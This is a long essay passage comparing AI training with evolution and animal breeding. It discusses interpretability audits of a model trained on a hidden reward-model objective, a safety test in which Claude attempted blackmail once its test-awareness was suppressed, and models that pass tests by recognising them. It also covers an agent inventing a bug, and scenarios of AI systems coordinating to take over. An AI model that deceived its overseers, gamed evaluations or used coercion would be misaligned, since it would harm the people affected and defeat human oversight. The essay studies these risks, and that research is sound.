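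This evidence weakens premise 4 (that nothing makes up for having fewer trials), but mainly for goals that developers can measure. For other goals, better search may make matters worse. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that, as the methods get stronger, the gap between high scores and natural behaviour will widen unless designers include naturalness in their rewards or feedback.

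## What looking inside a model adds to each attempt

Developers who cannot judge a model's motives from its answers might learn more by examining the network that produces them.

### Searching after the model has learned

Genes have to build a detector for a concept before the brain has learned that concept, but developers can let a model learn first and then search inside it for a concept such as "tree". If a second model encodes trees in a different place, developers can search again, so Turner's objection about people born blind would not apply to them.

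Developers also know roughly where to look. A language model passes text through a series of stages called layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. These numbers, or activations, change with every input, but the weights stay fixed after training. Developers built the residual stream in a known place, much as genes put the chick's memory store in a reliable one.

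A chick's detector works from the first days of life and influences what the chick learns, whereas developers who search a model late may find a concept only after the model has formed motives that involve it. They can examine earlier checkpoints, but that helps only if they can recognise a bad motive while it is still forming.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is one of the simplest tools for this search. To look for a concept of trees, developers first collect labelled examples, perhaps 500 passages about trees and 500 about other things. They run each passage through the model and record the activations at one layer, which gives them a list of numbers, h, for each passage. Suppose the list has 5,000 entries. They then fit a classifier, which multiplies each entry by a number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

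p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here w is the list of multipliers and b is a constant. A program adjusts both until p is close to 1 for the passages about trees and close to 0 for the others. The model does not change. The developers then test the probe on passages they did not use to fit it.

That test is essential because, with 5,000 multipliers and only 1,000 passages, the probe can almost always match the labels perfectly, even if someone assigned them by tossing a coin. The new passages should also differ from the old ones. If most of the original tree passages described gardens, the probe may have learned to detect gardens instead of trees, and testing it on a passage about a timber yard would reveal the mistake.

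A probe that passes shows that the activations at that layer contain information about trees that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the model uses this information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) makes this point and adds that each probe measures only one concept, which a researcher must choose in advance. A failed probe also proves little, because the concept may be in another layer or in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

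Motives are harder to probe for than trees because nobody can reliably label a model's truthful answers by the motive behind them, the way anyone can label passages by subject.

### A planted objective

Researchers can make up for the missing labels by training a model to have a motive they chose. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to hide this.

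*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the two stages of this training. In the first, the model learned from text that included invented documents about a paper on the biases of reward models, supposedly from the University of Oxford. That paper listed 52 preferences attributed to all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but one was a dislike of answers that told people to see a doctor. In the second stage, examples and rewards taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal the reason.

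Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. We can't tell from this how much the weights helped, because the successful teams also had the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that had worked in this game did so by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the training data.

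Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether an auditor could read the objective from the model alone. Their tool, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models. The first writes a short description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, so a description scores well only if it carries information about the activation. The trained autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations.

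Auditing agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 were given the tool and could also talk to the target model. An agent succeeded if it established that the target knew that its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found descriptions of the target's activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". Without access to any training data, agents with the tool succeeded between 12 and 15 per cent of the time. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

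The target's weights were the same in every audit, so the improvement came entirely from a better tool for reading them. Treating access to the weights as understanding of them would have hidden both this improvement and how much the agents still missed. Even with the better tool, more than eight in ten audits failed.

The agents had some help that an auditor of an ordinary model would lack, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set the tool to read a layer where earlier researchers had already found a pattern for reward-model bias. When they set it to a later layer, the descriptions included particular habits but not the idea that connected them.

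Searching the training data also worked better than reading the model in this case. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage often looked up "reward model" and found the invented Oxford documents almost at once. Adding the new tool did not improve their results. Anthropic replies that in practice the data responsible for a bad motive might be extremely rare, or there might be no specific data to find. That is a good reason to develop such tools, though this experiment did not test either possibility.

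### Words the model might say

Gurnee and colleagues developed a cheaper tool, the Jacobian lens, that also works without labels. For each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change in the activations there would change the activations at the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final ÷ ∂h_ℓ.

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, a table of numbers, and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later.

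Many of these words never appear in the model's answer. When the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared partway through the layers, although the model only wrote "8". When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". This shows that the model was using the pattern, which a probe alone could not have shown.

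The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 at the start of answers from the model in the auditing game, even when it was asked for 17 times 23. Neither appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew which words to count. In their examples, the two words were mixed in with ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant", so an auditor who did not know the objective could easily have missed them.

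Most of the evidence on both tools comes from Anthropic researchers studying Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) mentions one outside check, by Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models. He replicated some of the findings on a model anyone can download.

### How many trials one inspection replaces

Inspection can sometimes show why an attempt failed, which an animal's death never does.

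Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian well before the answer began, and before the user had mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each answered in a different language, the descriptions kept referring to that language before the model used it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found matching examples.

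The saving could be large. Suppose the data had come in 100 batches and only one was bad. Developers working by trial and error could retrain the model with half of the suspect batches removed, see whether the fault persisted, and repeat. They would need about seven rounds, which would cost $280 million at $40 million each, the earlier estimate for retraining a model like GPT-4.5 from a late checkpoint. However, they could have searched the data for English questions with Russian answers without looking inside the model. The descriptions gave them a good guess about what to search for, but that guess is worth less than seven retrainings if someone would soon have made it anyway.

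Inspection can be more useful when an attempt appears to have succeeded. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled a company's email and learned that the executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while it was still reading the emails. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for these and similar words and repeated the test, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 per cent.

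More runs of the original test would not have revealed this, because the model would have kept recognising the scenario as staged. They would only have made developers more confident in a misleading result. Developers needed the lens to remove the model's suspicion and see what happened. They could notice the suspicion without it, since the model had written that the scenario was a test in 71 per cent of the original runs. Removing the patterns may have disturbed the model in other ways, so the 7 per cent is not an estimate of how it would behave in a real office. In most of the altered runs it still refused, saying that blackmail is wrong.

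It is hard to find clear public cases from 2026 in which a developer decided whether to release a model based on what it found inside. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deploying them, but it cited the large increase in Mythos Preview's capabilities as its reason for not making that model generally available. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests. The case of the Russian answers comes closer to supporting the argument, because researchers identified particular training data that developers could correct before the next attempt.

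### Why a concept is not a motive

A worrying word found inside a model may reflect what the model has read rather than a goal it has. Gurnee and colleagues examined several checkpoints of a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. At the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". These words were already common at a checkpoint where the model had read documents about cheating but had not yet been trained with rewards. They became more common after rewards taught it to cheat. The words therefore partly reflected the model's reading, and someone who saw only the earlier checkpoint could not have told how much of the signal reflected a plan.

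The same behaviour can also look different through different tools. In one kind of test, Opus 4.6 received a wrong result from a calculator or similar program and gave the user the right answer without mentioning the discrepancy. The lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result arrived. Gurnee and colleagues think the word reflects the model's instructions, which had described the program's output as private, rather than a plan to deceive. In a similar case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. They concluded that it had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. A second method supported their conclusion by showing that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own answer more than on the program's.

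Researchers can learn more about a model's motives by changing what it represents and watching its choices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its standing instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description of the model's activations and changed "rewarded" to "penalized". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model, which then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is fairly good evidence that the model chose even numbers because of the promised reward, though it was a toy setting and changes to the prompt easily altered the model's behaviour.

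Gurnee and colleagues also tried to build something like a motive and then check it. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what it should write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They then asked it, without any such interruption, to summarise progress in 27 long transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. On a scale from 0 (admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting it as real), its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after this training.

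After the training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens. Removing the patterns for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22, while doing the same to the untrained model left it at 0.25. A second test measured whether the model would follow hidden instructions to mislead a user. The training lowered that score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the patterns raised it only to 0.23, so some of the improvement must have depended on something the researchers had not found.

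This result counts a little against premise 2, that developers face a problem comparable to evolution's. The model already had concepts of honesty, and the training got it to apply them in a new situation without anyone having to say where in the model they were. The lens then let the researchers check what had changed, though they measured the effect in only two kinds of test.

### What the tools leave out

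The patterns that the lens can read account for less than a tenth of the variation in a model's activations, but they matter more than that share suggests. Gurnee and colleagues split the pattern for a concept into a part the lens can read and the rest. Swapping the readable part put a new concept among the model's top five answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. This experiment tested only what the model reports, and other behaviour can depend on the rest of the pattern.

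In one experiment that shows the gap, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the readable pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. Writing Spanish is well practised and does not seem to need the readable pattern. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens might also miss a misaligned behaviour if training had reinforced it often enough. The lens works one token at a time, so it can miss an idea that has no single-word name, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers.

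Natural language autoencoders can express more complicated ideas, but some of their descriptions are false. One description quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable than claims that don't. Researchers can check a quotation against the text, but they have no such record of what a model was planning. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical. In the blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and they detected suspicion less often than the model had openly expressed it.

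Later models may be harder to inspect. Researchers have checked these tools mainly on faults they planted or could confirm in some other way, and nobody knows whether the tools will work on a system whose concepts are less like ours. Even the most direct method, reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works, can become less useful from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A developer who has validated a tool on one model therefore has to validate it again on the next, which takes more trials on faults whose causes the developer already knows.

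## What choosing deliberately among models adds

Even with tools for examining a network's internals, developers decide whether to keep, retrain or discard a model mostly from its behaviour in tests. Natural selection also keeps some designs and discards others, but nobody chooses which traits it favours. Animal breeders do choose the traits they want, so some people think breeding is a better comparison for AI development than evolution in the wild.

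### Breeding for friendliness

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, that natural selection is a relatively weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He imagined people breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). He thought these humans would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly ones kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it would plausibly break down only at abilities very far beyond ours.

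Christiano gave little argument for this, and he called the conclusion from breeding "much more tentative" than the one people draw from evolution. In another exchange, he said that training an AI system to accept correction is more like breeding an animal for docility than breeding it to care about one complicated goal. If he is right, developers may only need to instill one of the easier motives.

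Others have since extended the comparison, pointing out that breeders control an animal's surroundings as well as its choice of mate, much as developers choose both the training text and the rewards. On this view, breeding should be judged by what breeders selected for, which was good behaviour around people and not the pursuit of genetic fitness. They mostly got it, and the breeds that attack people are mostly those selected for aggression. Training might work better than breeding, because a breeder must wait for a useful variant to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in a useful direction. A language model can also learn the concept of what people want from a companion, which a dog's genome doesn't contain.

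The same writers concede that a dog's good nature might not be enough if the dog were much more intelligent. An extremely intelligent dog might replace people with owners who loved it more and played with it longer. They suggest improving intelligence and motives together and checking frequently, as a developer might alternate between training for ability and training for character.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich defend a similar comparison against Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems. Hendrycks relies on a minimal definition of natural selection, requiring only that individuals vary, that some leave more copies than others, and that copies resemble their originals. Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets this definition, yet it has produced meek and obedient animals. They argue that the outcome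 depends on who controls reproduction, and that so far people decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release.

They don't equate domesticated with safe. An army could select AI systems for lethality, and some breeds of dog are dangerous even to their owners. But their account includes a way for developers to benefit from more trials. A useful variant in a shark could not spread to mammals, whereas AI developers can copy an improvement from one line of models into another. A company can therefore learn from its rivals' trials as well as its own, if the rivals publish them.

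### The reply from the other side

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the evolution comparison in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers resemble natural selection rather than an engineer, because developers reward behaviour without knowing which mechanism inside the model produces it. Squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more winters, so squirrels now hoard nuts without needing to understand winter. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to similarly strengthen whatever mechanism is easiest to produce and improves behaviour soonest.

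Breeders get tame animals without knowing the mechanism either, so this point alone doesn't refute Christiano. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better reply, which is that the training data doesn't distinguish answers that really help users from answers that make users say they helped. A model could learn to aim for either, and they take the flattery of recent models as a sign that models often learn the second.

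*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* accepts that gradient descent differs from natural selection but argues that the difference makes matters worse. Selection can add only a few bits a generation to a small genome, which has no room for complete instructions on when lying is safe, so producing people who care about honesty to some degree was simpler. A neural network has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can learn to seem honest wherever honesty earns a reward.

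This is a serious objection to treating finer control as purely an advantage, because a process that can teach more detail can also teach more exceptions. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't measure how often this happens. They also acknowledge that gradient descent has some bias towards simpler solutions, and "be honest" may be simpler than "be honest except when nobody can check".

Other defenders of the evolution comparison point to traits that selection overlooks. A tiger's orange coat hides it from prey that can barely tell orange from green, but anyone with human colour vision can easily see it. Breeders who wanted dogs with flat faces also got dogs with breathing trouble. An AI system could likewise have the behaviour that developers test for and another trait that none of their tests would reveal. Dogs vary within fairly narrow limits because breeders start with dogs, and these defenders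 think AI systems could vary much more.

Critics answer that many motives would pass a given test, but this doesn't mean that training is equally likely to produce each of them. If training favours simple solutions, it will tend to produce the simplest motive that fits the data. Neither side has shown whether honesty is that motive.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, are more optimistic about what training produces. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, an AI company they founded, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They compare training to upbringing and say that a child raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too. They also dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives because training produced the friendliness.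 By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to work might be planning to poison the office.

The example of a colleague who brings cookies works when nobody selected the colleague for bringing them. If an employer had instead fired everyone who didn't bring cookies and kept hiring until someone did, the cookies would be much weaker evidence of generosity, though it would still be absurd to suspect poison.

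### Tame foxes in Siberia

The best-known experiment on breeding for friendliness began in 1959. National Geographic reports that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues at the Institute of Cytology and Genetics gathered 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms and selected only for tameness. They did not train the foxes, because they wanted any change to come from inheritance.

Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog* (2017) describes the early tests. Each morning Lyudmila Trut, who managed the experiment, put on thick gloves, approached each fox, opened its cage and slid a stick inside. She bred the calmest foxes with one another, then chose the tamest of their pups as the next parents.

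*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) reports that the researchers typically let no more than 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females breed. By the earlier formula, choosing one male in 20 yields 4.3 bits and one female in five yields 2.3, compared with 1 bit when half the animals breed.

By the fourth generation, a fox called Ember was wagging his tail. In the sixth, about 2 per cent of the pups licked Trut's hand, rolled over for belly rubs and cried when people left. That share rose to 10 per cent in the seventh generation, 18 per cent by the tenth, 35 per cent by the twentieth, and between 70 and 80 per cent by the time Trut wrote her 1999 account. Foxes breed once a year, so the first six generations took about six years.

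The foxes were also friendly to people who hadn't tested them. Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* describes one of the tamest females lying down beside the researcher who had opened her cage, then letting a visiting general pet her head at length. Anna Kukekova, who studies the foxes, told National Geographic that they remind her of golden retrievers, which hardly distinguish good people from bad ones or friends from strangers. This is encouraging if the worry is that a trained motive will fail outside the test, but an AI system that was as obliging to everyone would also help criminals.

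Some biologists think people have concluded too much from the experiment. They traced the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had kept foxes in captivity long before Belyaev began. A fox that panics in a cage is less likely to raise pups, so farming had probably already removed some of the most fearful animals. This greatly weakens any claim that selection turned wild foxes into pets in six years, but it casts much less doubt on the recorded rise from 2 to 35 per cent over the next 14 generations, because that rise took place after the experiment began.

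The foxes' farmed ancestry may even make them a better comparison with AI, because developers who retrain a model from a checkpoint also begin with something that earlier work has partly shaped. The foxes show that strict, deliberate selection can greatly strengthen an existing tendency within 20 generations, far fewer than the 100,000 over which the human brain grew rapidly. They don't show that breeders could create a new motive as fast, because foxes already had fear, curiosity and attachment to other foxes, and the researchers could alter the balance among them.

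It is harder to tell what motives the researchers produced. They placed foxes that wagged their tails and whined in a higher class than foxes that let people handle them but showed no friendly response. In the sixth generation, they had to add a still higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes eager for human contact. A fox could reach the lowest of these three classes merely by being less afraid. Trut explains that selecting for tameness means selecting for changes in hormones and neurochemicals, which could easily reduce fear without creating affection.

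The elite foxes whimpered for attention, so they evidently wanted people's company rather than merely tolerating it. But wanting someone's company is different from caring what happens to that person, and the tests were not designed to distinguish the two.

The foxes could not have improved their chances of breeding by working out what the researchers wanted. The elite pups sought human contact before they were a month old, when they were too young to understand that they were being bred for it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that deliberate selection works quickly, but it provides no evidence about selection among candidates that understand the test.

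### Surviving a lion and passing a test

Deliberate choice can also make the developers' position worse than evolution's. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's contrast between breeding and nature, that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas "nature cares nothing for appearances". An antelope has to actually escape a lion to survive. Natural selection acts on such real outcomes, although luck decides many deaths and selection can't prepare animals for dangers that their ancestors never met. Developers choosing among models before release rely on test results, and a model can pass a test without having the motive that the test is meant to detect.

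Suppose that half of the models a developer trains have a bad motive. Good models always pass the test, and bad ones pass 10 per cent of the time. Out of 200 models, 100 good ones and 10 bad ones will pass, so the chance that a passing model is bad is

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.55 = 1/11.

If a model fails, the developer trains another from scratch and tests that. Making up to ten attempts instead of one raises the chance of having a passing model to release from 55 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. But the model that passes still has a 1 in 11 chance of being bad, however many independent attempts came before it.

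Now suppose the developer starts using the test as part of training, and bad models learn to pass it half the time. The chance that a passing model is bad rises to 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 1 in 3. The share of all models that pass also rises, from 55 to 75 per cent, which looks like progress. The developer cannot tell from the pass rate alone whether the models have improved, because real progress could produce the same rise. If bad models still passed only 10 per cent of the time but 72 per cent of the candidates were now good, about 75 per cent would again pass, and only 1 in 27 of those would be bad.

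The table varies the share of bad candidates and how often they pass. Good models always pass.

| Candidates that are bad | Bad ones that pass | All candidates that pass | Chance that a passing model is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10 per cent | 55 per cent | 1 in 11 |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 75 per cent | 1 in 3 |
| 50 per cent | 5 per cent | 52.5 per cent | 1 in 21 |
| 95 per cent | 10 per cent | 14.5 per cent | about 2 in 3 |

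Much of the dispute about evolution and breeding concerns the first column. Yudkowsky and Soares expect nearly all candidates for a very capable system to have bad motives, while Barnett and colleagues expect training to produce roughly what developers train for. A better test helps whoever is right. Halving the rate at which bad models pass cuts the chance of keeping a bad model from 1 in 11 to 1 in 21, while doubling the number of retries leaves it at 1 in 11.

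Developers don't know in advance what share of candidates are bad, and a long search can suggest that the share is high. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that half of the candidates are good or that only 5 per cent are. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the lower figure is almost certainly right, and the eleventh model is bad with a probability of about 65 per cent. The developer therefore has less reason to trust this model than one that passed on the first attempt.

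The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but ten runs from the same checkpoint are not, because they may all inherit the same flaw. If the flaw makes them all bad, and each has a separate 10 per cent chance of passing, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Further retries from that checkpoint would only raise the chance that the developer ends up with a bad model that looks good.

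### When a model recognises the test

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that, at some level of ability, AI systems with a very wide range of motives would do well in training, because doing well preserves their influence over the world. Bad models would then pass the test almost as often as good ones. In the example, about half of the passing models would be bad, the same share as before the test.

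Boudry and Friederich consider a similar objection to their comparison with domestication. An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfish motives. They answer that only an already selfish system would do this, so the objection can't explain how selection would make a system selfish in the first place.

That is a reasonable answer to Hendrycks, who claims that selection will create selfishness, but it is much less reassuring for developers. Training might instil an unwanted motive in a single run, without any gradual selection for selfishness, and the motive need not be selfish. A system that cared only about finishing its tasks would also have a reason to pass a test if failing meant that developers would change it. Developers have to consider such cases, even though Boudry and Friederich set them aside because they would not involve natural selection.

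Models can already recognise some tests. In the blackmail test that Gurnee and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually wrote that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. Zero cases in 180 runs would normally give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below about 1.7 per cent. When the researchers suppressed the model's suspicion, the rate was 7 per cent, about four times that limit. The limit was correct for a scenario that the model believed was staged, but the developers wanted to know how it would behave in scenarios it believed were real.

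This doesn't show that the model was hiding a wish to blackmail people. Someone who suspects that a scene is fictional may treat it as fiction. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks a test is a game might do things in it that it would never do to real people. In both cases, the developers learn less than they would expect from the number of runs.

Developers also can't deal with the problem by discarding the runs in which a model writes that it is in a test, because the remaining runs may include some in which it had the same suspicion and didn't mention it. Tools that read the model's activations can look for unspoken suspicion, but they are still unreliable.

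A common precaution is to keep some tests out of training. Chen and colleagues hid one test for each failure from their automated researchers. The gains carried over to the hidden tests, so the agents had found more than tricks for the tests they could see.

How much a hidden test adds depends on why bad models pass the visible one. If 10 per cent of them pass each test by luck, independently, only 1 per cent pass both, and a model that passes both has a 1 in 101 chance of being bad. But if the same 10 per cent pass because they can recognise any test, they will pass the hidden one too, and the chance remains 1 in 11. Developers therefore gain little from a hidden test that looks as artificial as the others, and would gain more from one that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work.

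Hidden tests also become less reliable with reuse. Suppose a developer rejects a model because of a hidden test, changes the training in response and uses the same test again. The test has never appeared in the training data, but the developer is now choosing training methods partly by how well the resulting models do on it. After enough rounds, bad models may pass it as often as they pass the visible tests. The fox researchers could use their test for decades because no fox learned from the results, although they had to add a class when too many foxes were reaching the top one.

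Developers most need to know what share of bad models pass, and they can estimate it by deliberately giving some models a bad motive. Christiano thinks that researchers can study in advance how an AI system might fake good behaviour to deceive its developers. If a developer planted bad motives in 100 models and 10 of them passed, the true pass rate would probably lie between 5 and 18 per cent. If half of the candidates were bad, a passing model would then have about a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being bad.

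Planted motives may be easier to detect than those that arise by accident, so the real figure could be worse. But even a rough estimate may be worth more than another attempt. If planting a motive cost a hundredth as much as retraining a model like GPT-4.5 from a late checkpoint, planting one in each of the 100 models would cost $40 million in total, the same as one retraining.

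## Attempts that can be survived and the one that may not be

Planting bad motives in 100 models is a safe experiment as long as none of the models can do lasting harm. Nearly all the trials counted so far were safe in this sense. Each used up a life, some computing time or some money, and another trial could follow.

Natural selection never ran out of trials. When an antelope dies, the herd goes on breeding, and when a lineage dies out because its drives served it badly, other lineages remain. AI developers may face a critical try, which is an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. If an AI system killed everyone or permanently took control away from people, nobody could use the lesson to improve the next design.

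Having many attempts is dangerous when a failure can end the series. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of ending it. The chance of getting through 100 attempts is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the 1 per cent is instead the chance of losing one chick, a hen loses one chick on average over 100 attempts, and her line continues.

### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky argued in June 2022 that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" with a dangerously intelligent system, because a failure would kill everyone. He accepted that they could first gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work, and that most of the danger comes from not having those retries.

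Yudkowsky expected the information from weaker systems to fall short because some faults appear only in stronger ones. One example is behaving well in order to deceive developers. He reasoned that if we know nothing else about the order in which faults appear, we should guess that this deception comes somewhere in the middle. About half of the alignment problems of a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people) would then first appear after it. Developers could try to produce the later problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee them, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still worked on the stronger system. The estimate of half is only a guess, and researchers have since trained much weaker models to conceal their motives, so they can study at least some late problems early.

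*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, May 2026) restates the claim with examples from engineering and war. One is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA built to receive new software by radio so that engineers could fix faults they had not foreseen. In November 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction.

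AI developers make a similar repair when they go back to a checkpoint. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o in about a day because the company still controlled the computers and the faulty model did nothing to stop it. A more capable system might copy itself elsewhere or mislead the people in charge of it, and then the old weights would be of little use. A plan such as Anthropic's "bumpers", which depends on catching mistakes and retraining, works only while developers can still do both.

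The other probe, Mars Observer, cost $813 million and flew for 11 months before NASA lost contact, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators think a valve probably leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, ran tests on the ground and knew the relevant physics almost exactly, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity. NASA's knowledge wasn't enough to make the mission succeed, though Yudkowsky stresses that it helped, since the mission would have failed far sooner without it.

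Both cases show how a lesson can fail to carry over, but neither failure was critical for NASA, which went on sending probes to Mars. Yudkowsky himself says that the loss of Mars Observer was final only for the mission and the people who had staked part of their careers on it. He also chose two failures, so we can't infer from them how often careful preparation fails.

He argues that the step to superintelligence is much bigger than the step from a test chamber to space, partly because people understand AI models far less well than NASA understood space. No one can safely test a system that is able to kill everyone, either. He says that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you could trust them with a billion, because they can tell when stealing would be worthwhile. This is the problem of test recognition again, but here the test differs much more from the real situation.

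### Whether there has to be a critical try

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, points out that a critical try need not be alarming, because what matters is how likely failure is. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because the water might contain poison.

For AI, Carlsmith links the idea to a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. Once AI systems have this ability, people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do. He distinguishes several ways in which this could come about:

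- One system could take over without help from any other AI system.
- A group of systems could take over together, and they are able to coordinate.
- A group could disempower people without coordinating, if its members all sought power within the same short period.
- The same could happen over a longer period, with some systems seeking power months or years after others.

He thinks people may be able to prevent the first situation by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system. The second is harder to prevent, because people will probably need AI systems to guard against other AI systems, and the guards might join them. Keeping the systems from communicating would help, but it would not rule out the third situation, in which a war or another system's rebellion might give them all a reason to act at once. The fourth is easier to avoid than the third, since people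 have more time to notice and correct each case.

So a critical try is not inevitable, and its timing depends on how power is spread between people and AI systems and on how intelligent the systems are. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, doubts that the first situation will arise. He argues that new models need too much capital for one of them to gain a decisive advantage. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying alignment is easier than he expected because developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve. Neither argument covers the second situation, in which many systems with similar faults, perhaps copies of one model, act together.

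Another critic says that "first try" is the wrong name. The first general AI systems were too weak to overpower humanity, and developers will probably align many more before any is strong enough. If one eventually disempowers people, "last try" would be a better name. The critic adds that it might not be humanity's try either, since AI systems would probably have done much of the work on it.

This is a fair correction for anyone who imagines that developers will build a superintelligence with no earlier models to learn from. But it doesn't make the attempt less dangerous, because developers would learn that it was their last only by failing. Participants in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay drew a more useful distinction between "first" and "critical". An attempt is first to the degree that it differs from everything before it, and critical if failure is unacceptable. A tenth launch of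 the same spacecraft with new astronauts is critical for them but hardly a first try. A new toaster design is a first try, but its failure would be acceptable.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects several attempts that are both first and critical. If AI systems build their own successors, each generation will differ from the last and might be able to deceive its makers. Kokotajlo guesses that developers would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at a single critical try if their only other handicap were the usual optimism about their own projects. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of succeeding at both would be about 44 per cent. After adding secrecy, poor understanding of the systems and pressure from competitors, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent if companies carry on as they are. These are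 rough personal estimates, but someone who thinks each step is fairly safe may still worry about the whole series, because the risk grows with each step.

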